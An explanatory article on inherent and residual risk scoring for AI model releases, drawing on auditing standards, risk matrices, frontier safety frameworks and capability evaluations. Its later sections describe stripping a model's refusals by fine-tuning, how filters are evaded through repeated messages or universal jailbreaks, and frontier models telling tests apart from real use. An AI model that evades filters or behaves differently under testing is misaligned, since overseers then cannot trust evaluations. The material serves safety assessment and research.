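# Inherent and residual risk scoring for AI release decisions

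## What do inherent and residual risk mean, and how does a risk register score them?

A risk register is a table in which an organisation lists what could go wrong, one risk per row. Each row includes a score, the controls that apply to the risk, and an owner who is responsible for it. Controls are measures that change a risk, such as a lock, a second signature on a cheque or a smoke alarm. Organisations often score each risk twice, once for inherent risk, which is the risk before accounting for controls, and once for residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for them.

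The same two ideas apply to releasing AI models. A company may find that its new model could help somebody do serious harm. It then adds safeguards (the usual word in AI for controls) and has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. Accountants and corporate risk managers had terms for this kind of judgement decades earlier, though they never fully agreed on what all of them meant.

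### Likelihood, impact and controls

Each score combines two ratings: likelihood, which is how probable or frequent the event is over a stated period, and impact, which is how bad it is if it happens. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines likelihood as the "chance of something happening" in its risk management vocabulary, ISO 31073, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). An assessor may express likelihood as a probability, as a frequency or in general terms. ISO prefers the word consequence for impact and defines it as the "outcome of an event affecting objectives"; other writers say severity. ISO defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", but cautions that risk controls "do not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect."

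A likelihood means little without a stated time period. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004), a framework from a committee of five American accounting and finance associations, gives the example of a Californian company worried about an earthquake above 6.0 on the Richter scale. With no time limit the earthquake is close to certain, but within the next two years it is much less likely, and the company can sensibly compare it with its other risks.

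To rate a likelihood or an impact, most organisations pick from a short scale with a written definition for each step. Curtis and Carey (2012), in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, a guide that COSO commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte, prefer five steps. Three steps spread the risks out too little, and ten tempt assessors to spend time on whether something is a six or a seven. These are their illustrative entries for frequency and for harm to people:

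| Rating | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Frequent: once in 2 years or more often | Extreme: significant injuries or deaths |
| 4 | Likely: once in 2 to 25 years | Major: limited in-patient care |
| 3 | Possible: once in 25 to 50 years | Moderate: out-patient treatment |
| 2 | Unlikely: once in 50 to 100 years | Minor: minor injuries or none |
| 1 | Rare: once in 100 years or less often | Incidental: no injuries |

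The full impact scale also covers financial losses, press coverage, trouble with regulators and staff departures. An assessor scores a risk by the worst entry that applies, so a risk that meets any one condition for a 5 scores 5, even if its other effects are mild.

### Scoring a row

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose AI model and also runs a support chatbot for a chain of shops. The scores below are illustrative.

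1. Name the event. "Misuse" is only a topic. "A user causes mass harm with the model's help" is an event, and an assessor can ask how often it would happen. Call it row A.
2. Score it without the controls. The assessors give row A a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5. Many organisations multiply the two, which makes 15.
3. List the controls. Row A has one, a filter: a classifier around the model that blocks harmful requests and harmful answers.
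4. Score it again with the controls in place. The filter stops most attempts, so the likelihood falls to 1. The impact stays at 5, because an attempt that gets past the filter does as much damage as it would have done without one. The residual score is 5.
5. Compare the result with what is acceptable. ISO calls the yardstick "risk criteria", and the organisation should settle it before anyone knows the score.
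6. Choose a response. COSO lists four: avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. For row A that could mean holding the model back, adding more safeguards, buying insurance, or releasing the model and living with the 5.

Steps three to six often repeat, because each new control requires a new residual score. ISO adds that a treatment, its word for anything an organisation does to change a risk, can also create new risks, which need their own rows.

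Row B is "a support chatbot gives wrong opening hours". This happens very often but does little harm, so it gets a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1. The company accepts the risk and does nothing about it, which in COSO's scheme implies that the inherent risk was already tolerable.

| Row | Event | Inherent score | Control | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A user causes mass harm with the model's help | 3 × 5 = 15 | Filter | 1 × 5 = 5 |
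| B | A support chatbot gives wrong opening hours | 5 × 1 = 5 | None | 5 × 1 = 5 |

The two rows get the same score, which few people would defend, because one risk results in deaths and the other in a wasted trip to the shops.

A common mistake is to lower both numbers in the residual column of row A because "we have a filter", say to a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 3. The score is then 3, and mass harm ranks below wrong opening hours. The filter justifies the lower likelihood but not the lower impact. COSO illustrates the difference with a computer centre in a stormy region. A continuity plan reduces the damage from a storm without changing the chance of one. Moving the centre elsewhere makes a storm less likely, but a comparable storm would hit the new building just as hard. Anyone filling in the residual column therefore has to ask which of the two numbers each control affects.

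A popular picture of inherent and residual risk may encourage the slip. A Tennessee state government handout, *Inherent and Residual Risk*, compares controls to a filter with water running through it, with inherent risk above and a smaller pool of residual risk below. The picture is easy to remember, but it shows risk as a single amount, so a smaller pool doesn't show whether the harm became rarer or milder.

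The drop from 3 to 1 also doesn't show how much the filter reduced the frequency. On the scale above, a 3 is an event every 25 to 50 years and a 1 is anything rarer than once a century. The score would fall from 3 to 1 whether the filter cut the frequency from once in 50 years to once in 100 or cut it a thousandfold. The impact scale is also open at its upper end, so a handful of deaths and ten thousand deaths both score 5. After the filter, row A is at the open end of both scales, where a single score covers the widest range of cases.

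### The risk matrix

A risk matrix, also called a heat map, is a grid of likelihood against impact whose cells give a score or a colour. Regions of the grid represent levels such as low, medium, high or very high, and an organisation with more appetite for risk draws the boundaries closer to the corner where both ratings are highest. Curtis and Carey note that some organisations draw the boundaries to give impact somewhat more weight than likelihood. In their example, a risk with moderate impact and frequent likelihood is high, while one with extreme impact and possible likelihood is very high, although the ratings multiply to 15 in both cases. Row A has extreme impact and possible likelihood before the filter, so on such a matrix it would outrank other risks with the same product.

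The multiplication needs care partly because ratings from 1 to 5 are labels for steps on a scale. Curtis and Carey call them "not suitable for mathematical manipulation", but acknowledge that some organisations multiply them for a preliminary ranking. They describe a second pass through the ranked list, in which managers consider impact alone, how fast the harm would arrive, and the gap between current and desired risk.

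In their worked case, a company starts with 60 risks, rates them through interviews, a workshop and a survey, and plots the results. Twelve fall in the very high region and go to the executives and the board, who could not have given all 60 the same attention.

Australian government agencies use a matrix to rate the risks of their own AI projects. Officials who follow the guidance page *Inherent risk assessment* rate the likelihood and consequence of each category of risk, read the risk rating off the matrix and record their reasons. They must consider misuse and system failure as well as the intended use. Where they are unsure or disagree, they take the higher rating. The project's overall rating is the highest rating in any category, so many rows like B cannot offset a row like A.

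### Without which controls?

COSO defined inherent risk as the risk an organisation would face if its managers did nothing to make the event less likely or less damaging. It defined residual risk as "the risk that remains after management's response to the risk".

Curtis and Carey report that organisations use the two terms in two ways. Some define inherent risk as the level they would face if their existing controls failed, and residual risk as the level if those controls work as designed. Others define inherent risk as today's level, with existing controls working, and residual risk as the level they expect after adding controls they are still considering. Curtis and Carey accept both approaches. The first shows how much the organisation depends on its existing controls, and the second helps a manager choose between new ones. The Australian guidance takes the second approach, since its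 inherent risk assumes that "only existing baseline or standard controls are in place".

The difference matters in practice for AI because developers commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they put any filter around it. If the assessors treat that training as a control, row A's inherent score should describe the model with its refusals removed. If they treat it as part of the model, the score already includes the benefit. Two companies could therefore publish the same score of 3 for quite different dangers, and readers couldn't tell unless each company also stated which controls it had left out. In row A, the filter is the only control under assessment, so the 3 describes the model as trained, with the filter switched off.

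### Where the two terms come from

Inherent risk was a formal term in American auditing by 1984. An auditor worries about audit risk, the risk of approving accounts that contain a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to matter. Three things have to go wrong together. A misstatement has to arise, the company's own controls have to miss it, and the auditor has to miss it too. Hence the formula:

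audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The wording of the definitions has hardly changed since. The standard that took effect in 1984, *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, is now in the archive of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States. It defines inherent risk as an item's susceptibility to a material misstatement "assuming that there are no related controls". Cash, for example, is easier to steal than coal. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Some of it always remains because every system of controls has limits. The current standard, PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), still defines inherent risk as susceptibility "before consideration of any related controls".

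Inherent risk was added to the audit risk formula in 1984. An earlier American standard had in effect set it at one because it was hard and costly to measure, so auditors planned as though a material error were certain to exist. Leslie (1984) calculated the effect of the change in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*. Suppose there is a 0.30 chance that the company's controls miss an error and a 0.10 chance that the auditor's own checks miss it. With inherent risk at one, audit risk is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. With inherent risk at 0.25, it drops to 0.0075, and an auditor aiming for 0.03 could skip the detailed testing.

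Leslie thought this reduction unjustified. When an auditor finds nothing, either every check missed an error or there was no error. The audit opinion depends on the chance that an error exists given that nothing turned up. With inherent risk at 0.25, that chance is 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.75), or about 0.01, which is close to the simple product of 0.0075. With inherent risk at 0.75, the product is 0.0225, but the chance of an undetected error is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.25), or about 0.083, more than three times as high. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000), later critics argued that the formula treats the component risks as independent when they depend on one another, and that ignoring this can bias the estimate.

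Unlike a register, the auditors' formula multiplies probabilities and has no term for impact. It accounts for size only through the word "material", which works as a cut-off. Both rate a danger separately from the defences against it. Leslie's arithmetic is still a useful warning to readers of a register, because a low residual score is less reassuring when it depends on strong controls over a high inherent risk than when the danger was small all along. Row A scores 5 only while the filter works, but row B would score 5 anyway. This is a good reason to keep the inherent column after the residual one is complete.

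COSO's 2004 framework extended inherent risk from misstatements in accounts to any event that could keep an organisation from its objectives, and paired it with residual risk. Under the framework, management assesses the inherent risk, develops its responses, and then considers the risk that remains. COSO updated the framework in 2017 (Journal of Accountancy, 2017). A summary of the draft by the accountant James R. Martin lists target risk alongside inherent and residual risk.

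The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the ISO text defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk treatment", but has no entry for inherent risk, risk register or risk matrix. A note to the definition says that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. A register can score only the risks someone has identified, so its scores cover, at best, the residual risk of those events.

### Capability tiers in place of a grid

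AI developers mostly assess their most capable models against capability thresholds rather than with a numeric grid. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. Developers sort models into tiers according to the thresholds they reach, and each tier calls for certain safeguards. This differs considerably from older risk management practice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, and that emerging safety practices for general-purpose models often diverge from established risk management frameworks, or may even undermine them.

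The distinction between inherent and residual risk still applies. When a developer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is assessing inherent risk, meaning what the model could do for a malicious user without safeguards. When it judges whether the safeguards for that tier are good enough, it is assessing residual risk. The tier replaces the impact score, because the developer has already decided that the harm is severe, as the assessors did when they gave row A an impact score of 5. Instead of scoring likelihood from 1 to 5, the developer has to argue from test results that the safeguards have made the harm unlikely enough.

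## How can the risk of an AI model without controls be assessed?

Inherent risk is hard to score if it means risk without any controls. Every working organisation already vets some of its staff, locks its doors and follows safety laws, so nobody has records of what happens without controls. The Australian guidance avoids this problem by counting baseline controls as part of the inherent state. Under a "no controls" definition, inherent scores depend on which controls each assessor imagines removing.

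### The objection that nobody can describe "no controls"

Jack Jones created Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that estimates how often a loss will occur and how large it will be. In the FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*, he compares a financial firm's cash management with its headquarters cafeteria. A cafeteria with no controls has no sanitation, no refrigeration and no checks on who gets hired as a cook, so people could die of food poisoning, yet most people would say that cash management has the higher inherent risk. Jones struggled to find any business process that would not be high risk without controls, so the score can't serve its main purpose of showing which processes need attention first. When he asks people to describe the "no controls" environment they have just rated, their descriptions always include controls.

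This problem also affects residual risk scores. Some organisations rate inherent risk at 8 and the controls at 4, then subtract to get a residual risk of 4. Others multiply the 8 by a control effectiveness of 50%. Apart from the problem of doing arithmetic on ratings, the figure for the controls measures an improvement on a state that nobody has defined. Security Art Work, a security firm's blog, attributes part of the confusion to ISO's definition of a control as a measure that modifies risk, which is broad enough to include criminal law and the lock on the front door.

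Jones proposes that the analyst measure current risk, identify the controls that matter most, and rerun the analysis without them. Inherent risk then means "the amount of risk that exists when key controls fail". Removing the controls one at a time also shows which one reduces risk the most.

Jones later accepted that the standard definition of inherent risk was too entrenched to replace. His *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk* uses the example of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. With no backups or paper trail, a commercial company probably goes out of business, so the loss is the value of the company. With no preventive measures either, an attack within twelve months is close to certain, so inherent risk is 100% of the company's value. This figure is defensible, but it doesn't help much with ranking because, as Jones notes, many other scenarios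 also give the value of the company. As an alternative, he suggests adding up the worst-case losses from an ordinary FAIR analysis.

His objection is strong against "no controls at all" but much weaker against comparing two states defined in writing. If a state is described as "Row A with the filter off and the refusal training left in", a reader can see what the score does and doesn't include. A cafeteria manager can't run a kitchen for a month without hygiene to see what happens, but an AI developer can switch off a filter, or train a copy of the model that doesn't refuse, and test it in private. The test covers only the model, so the assessor still has to estimate the effect of everything around it, including the police and the suppliers who check their customers.

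### Google's inherent risk assessment

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a formal stage in its process called the inherent risk assessment. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), this stage examines whether a model could contribute to a severe harm without appropriate safeguards.

Google starts with the four risk domains where it thinks severe harm is most likely to arise: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for machine learning research and misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It then maps the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to take them. Google calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked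 Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Domain | Tracked Capability Level | Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyber | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
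| Harmful manipulation | None | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) |
| Machine learning research and misalignment | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

The CBRN entries differ mainly in the size of the harm, so the threshold already includes a judgement about impact. In the misuse domains, Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the biological and chemical tier on help to novices instead uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Both baselines stay fixed as rival models improve. Google also leaves some controls in place. It regards misuse by its own staff as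 adequately covered by baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions, and adds nothing for it.

Google runs early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to one of these levels. The tests are built around the specific threats Google has identified. Testers supply extra computing time and scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and helps it work through a long task. They do this to measure the systems people are likely to build with the model as well as the bare model.

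Each Critical Capability Level also has an alert threshold, set slightly below it. Google doesn't run a full assessment on every version, so the lower threshold is meant to keep a model from reaching the critical level unnoticed between assessments. For example, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, Google disclosed in its model card that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

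When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan may add safeguards, or it may move the alert threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. Moving the threshold is sensible when it was set too low, but it also lets Google reset its safety margin just after a model has used up that margin, and readers outside the company have to trust Google's reasons.

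The last element is retesting. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it externally, though it may skip this for low-risk releases such as a small trial with trusted testers. A later version needs a new assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. To check, Google looks at the version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks after a round of further training, and sometimes runs lighter versions of the early warning tests.

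*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader trigger for testing. It recommends retesting the affected components after any material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tools or the way the developer releases the model. A developer that publishes a model it previously offered only through its own servers would therefore have to test again, even if the model's capabilities are unchanged.

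If Google finds at this stage that a model has reached none of the levels, it treats the risk as acceptable and requires no residual assessment, so later steps will not catch a capability that was missed.

### Testing a model with its safeguards removed

If a tester counts refusals as failed answers, a well-guarded model looks less capable than it is. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. SaferAI learned a lot about the safeguards on Opus 4.7 but could not fully measure what the model would do without them.

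Developers can assess this risk with a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model that will answer harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one set of model weights, the numbers that training produces, under several conditions. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, relaxes some of these safeguards, and a helpful-only version has none of them. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying capability and Fable 5.1 to see what an ordinary user would encounter, and states which one it used for each test. It also gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

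The card's executive summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", but its introduction describes the same configuration as having no safeguards. Scores from Mythos 5.1 and the helpful-only version are therefore not interchangeable, and only the helpful-only score clearly belongs in an inherent-risk column that excludes all safeguards.

A test's result can depend on which version of the model is tested. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, on a test of how well a model can run an online influence campaign by itself, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of the necessary ability, while the fully trained model refused. The refusal alone would not have shown whether the model could do the task. On a similar test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a harmful manipulation threshold. Anthropic called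 that result inconclusive because the test seems to have become so easy that it no longer separates strong models, and because the people being influenced were simulated.

Testers need to do more than remove a model's refusals, because a compliant model can still perform badly if it has poor tools or too little time. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Google warns that other people may put far more effort into elicitation than a company's assessors do, so assessments should be conservative. It makes an exception for machine learning research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself and can use its own rate of progress as evidence.

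### Fine-tuning a model to do harm

Elicitation has to go further for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, to undo its refusals or teach it new skills. Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which shows little about what a determined attacker could turn the model into.

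OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with strong machine learning skills, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

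The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it to be more capable in two areas.

- In biology, the model learned to work with a web browser on several collections of biology questions. The researchers had found that debugging laboratory protocols was the skill furthest from expert level, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.
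- In cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

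Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

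The training raised scores on the professional cybersecurity challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model made any progress in the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a good approach too early. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at a professional challenge for a 75% success rate. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

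Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk beyond existing open-weight models, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. They acknowledged that their training data were small, their tools were simple, and they had not fine-tuned the rival models, whose worst cases are therefore probably worse than their scores. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the original training data, and the researchers thought that putting it back might yield further gains. A tester can't simply switch off this safeguard, so even the fine-tuned gpt-oss was not a model without controls.

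The result also depends heavily on o3, because performing worse than o3 is reassuring only if o3 was correctly rated below High, which outsiders can't check. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR was satisfied on five of its six most urgent points. The sixth was a request for clear criteria for High, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not disclose them. The review was also limited in the attackers it covered. METR was not asked to consider what would happen if a better-resourced actor, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model heavily and published the new version.

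*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) has since applied the same approach to models of biological sequences. Its tests, called BioRiskEval, examine whether leaving dangerous data out of training still protects a model after harmful fine-tuning, and how much fine-tuning an attacker would need. Tse and colleagues at the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.ai now call worst-case fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release. They also want testers to try other forms of tampering, such as editing the weights directly or merging the model with another.

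The open-weight models available for comparison have become much more capable since gpt-oss. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI testing, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. A developer that compared a new model with GLM-5.2 could report a small marginal risk even if the new model were far more capable than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small increases can take open-weight models past a threshold without any single release appearing responsible.

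### Why a capability test gives a floor

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure may reflect the testers' methods rather than the model's limits. Later users might have better tools, more money or a technique that nobody had thought of. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Tse and colleagues make the same point about ordinary tests of open-weight models, and add that frontier models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which may also make scores too low. Harmful fine-tuning raises this lower bound, but it finds the worst case only for the attacks the testers tried.

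Tests can also overstate a model's risk. Evaluators don't have a model help build a real weapon, so most evaluations are proxies, harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. OpenAI holds that failing some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. A failure is informative only if reaching the threshold requires the tested skill and evaluators tried thoroughly to elicit it. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having done so, without direct evidence.

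### What a capability score leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of capability would not give the likelihood of harm, which also depends on how often people attempt it. For row A, suppose, with invented figures, that three people a year seriously attempt mass harm with the model's help while the filter is off, and that one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The expected frequency is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 events a year, or about one every 33 years, which scores 3 on the likelihood scale. If only one person tries every three years or so, the frequency is about one event in 300 years and the score is 1, even though the model and all its test results are the same.

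Capability tests inform only the one-in-a-hundred figure, and only part of it. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and must avoid being caught. OpenAI notes that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment that no model can supply. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that evaluators state which human steps and physical constraints remain after the model has helped, and whether the same capability also strengthens the defence.

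The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. Many people who download an open-weight model lack the skill or motive to remove its safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and the concern is the few who are highly motivated. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They warn against counting each group separately, because one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Their scheme assesses four dimensions: the model's capability, the deployment environment, the threat source and society's ability to withstand the harm. The same model can therefore exceed a risk threshold in one country but not in another.

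Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants, is one way to combine these pieces. The analyst follows each path from the system to the harm and estimates how likely and how severe the outcome is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that this can work for general-purpose models if assessors write down their assumptions and estimate in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is no accident history to support finer estimates. Bands that wide can span several steps of a five-step scale. If row A's 0.03 events a year could be ten times too high or ten times too low, the true frequency is between one event in about 300 years and one in about three, and the inherent likelihood score could be anything from 1 to 4.

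## Why does a filter lower likelihood and leave impact unchanged?

When a developer switches on the filter for row A, some of the people who would have caused mass harm with the model's help get a refusal instead. This makes the event less likely, so the likelihood score falls. The impact score measures how bad the harm would be if somebody did cause it. In that case the filter has already failed and can't make the harm any milder, so the impact score stays the same.

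When a filter stops an attempt, there is no event for the impact score to describe. When an attempt gets through, the attacker has the same answers an unfiltered model would have given and can do the same damage with them. Someone the filter turns away might still do harm with a textbook or another company's model, but that harm belongs in a different row because row A covers only harm done with this model's help.

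### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers draw this distinction as a bow-tie diagram, with the event in the middle, lines to its possible causes on the left, and lines to its possible consequences on the right. Bars across the lines represent controls. Those on the left prevent the event, and those on the right limit the damage once it has happened. *Inherently Confusing*, from the consultancy Risktec, similarly distinguishes control measures, which reduce an event's likelihood, from mitigation measures, which reduce its consequences. Risktec's "control" is therefore narrower than ISO's, which covers both sides of the diagram.

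One line in row A starts at the far left with a person who wants to kill a lot of people. This person opens an account, asks the model for help, gets an answer, buys materials, builds a weapon and uses it. The bars along the line include account checks, the filter, suppliers who vet their customers, and the police. To the right of the knot are hospitals, antidotes and evacuation plans. The filter is several steps before the knot, and if it doesn't cut the line there, the line continues to the knot as though the filter weren't there.

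### How many events a filter prevents

The expected number of events in row A is:

events per year = N × a × p

N is the number of serious attempts in a year, a is the share that would succeed without a filter, and p is the chance that the filter fails to stop one. Multiplying by the impact, S, gives the expected loss:

expected loss per year = N × a × p × S

The filter directly changes only p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A filter with a strong reputation might also discourage some people from trying, which would lower N, the number of attempts, but that would also change likelihood, not impact.

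Suppose there are 1,000 serious attempts a year and one in a hundred would succeed. Without a filter, p is 1 and there are 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 events a year. A filter that stops 95% of attempts lowers p to 0.05 and the number of events to 0.5 a year, or one every two years on average. If events are independent, the chance of a year with none is e^−0.5, or about 61%. The chance of at least one event in a year is therefore about 39%, and its impact would be the same as without the filter.

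The table shows the same calculation for stronger filters. The last column uses Curtis and Carey's five-step likelihood scale.

| Share of attempts stopped | Events per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 39% | 5 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 4 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |

The filter prevents 95% of events, but the likelihood score doesn't change because an event every two years still counts as "frequent". With this many attempts, the filter would have to stop 99.9% of them to justify the likelihood of 1 that the assessors gave row A.

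A filter makes harmful events rarer without making each one smaller. Suppose each event kills 1,000 people, and a 95% filter cuts the expected loss from 10,000 deaths a year to 500. With the filter, about 61% of years have no deaths, about 30% have 1,000, and the remaining 9% have 2,000 or more. An assessor who lowers the impact rating because the expected loss fell to 500 mistakes expected loss for the size of the harm and counts the filter twice. The filter already reduces expected loss by a factor of 20 through p, and taking another factor of 20 off S would make the reduction look like a factor of 400.

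The formula needs an accurate value of p, and a filter's average success rate can be a poor estimate of it. The value of p depends on how the filter performs against the ten attackers who would otherwise succeed, and they are probably better than most at getting past filters. In the worst case, the filter stops 950 attempts by people who would have failed anyway, and all ten capable attackers are among the 50 who get through. The filter has then stopped 95% of attempts but prevented none of the ten events. Critics of the auditors' formula similarly objected to treating its components as independent.

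An attempt also has to include everything one attacker tries, since people rarely give up after one refusal. If the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each message, someone who sends 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one through.

Filters can also fail for everyone at once, for instance when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past a model's safeguards that works on many harmful requests. If a filter works perfectly in nineteen years out of twenty and not at all in the other, its average p is still 0.05 and the average number of events is still 0.5 a year. The chance of any event in a given year is only about 5%, but a year when the filter fails brings about ten. The 39% figure assumes that failures are independent, so it doesn't account for this clustering. These complications all change how many events there are or how they cluster, but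 each event still has impact S.

### Rules in older fields

Engineers in several fields have had to decide which ratings a given control may change. The clearest rule comes from robot safety. Occupational Health & Safety's *A Simplified Method for Determining Residual Risk in RIA TR R15.306-2016* (2018) explains a method published by the robotics industry's American trade association. It rates each hazard by the severity of the injury, by people's exposure to the hazard, and by avoidance, which is how likely a person is to notice the danger and get out of the way. The article's argument is that once an assessor has the initial ratings and has chosen the controls, the residual ratings follow almost automatically:

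| Measure | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Falls to the lowest level | Prevented | No longer applies |
| Substitute a lesser hazard | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Add a safeguard, such as a guard around the machine | Unchanged | Prevented | No longer applies |
| Add warnings, training or an emergency stop | Unchanged | Unchanged | Improves by one level |

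Replacing a concentrated acid with a weaker one lowers severity, because the substance that reaches the skin does less damage. Putting a guard in front of the acid leaves severity unchanged, because the acid would do the same damage if it reached the skin. A filter is like the guard, so row A's impact score should stay where it is. The exposure column is harder to apply to filters. The robot method sets exposure to "prevented" when there is a safeguard, which may be reasonable for a steel cage that meets a standard but would be far too generous for a filter that lets 5% of attempts through.

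Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for examining each part of a product or process for ways it could fail. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Failure Mode, Effects Analysis* (2005), whose rating tables suit the car industry, rates every failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. Detection is rated in reverse, so 10 means existing checks will almost certainly miss the problem. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number of up to 1,000. Under this standard, the severity rating for a product can fall "only through a design change". For a manufacturing process, redesigning the process can also lower it.

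The same standard puts nearly the same condition on occurrence as on severity. Extra design testing lowers only the detection rating. A filter works much like an inspector at the end of a production line. The factory makes faulty parts as often as before, but fewer of them reach customers. Suppose a failure has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 4 and a detection rating of 10, and much better inspection lowers the detection rating to 2. The risk priority number drops from 400 to 80, but the severity is still 10. Teams must therefore still give the failure special attention before they turn to the rest, because that requirement covers any failure with a severity of 9 or 10.

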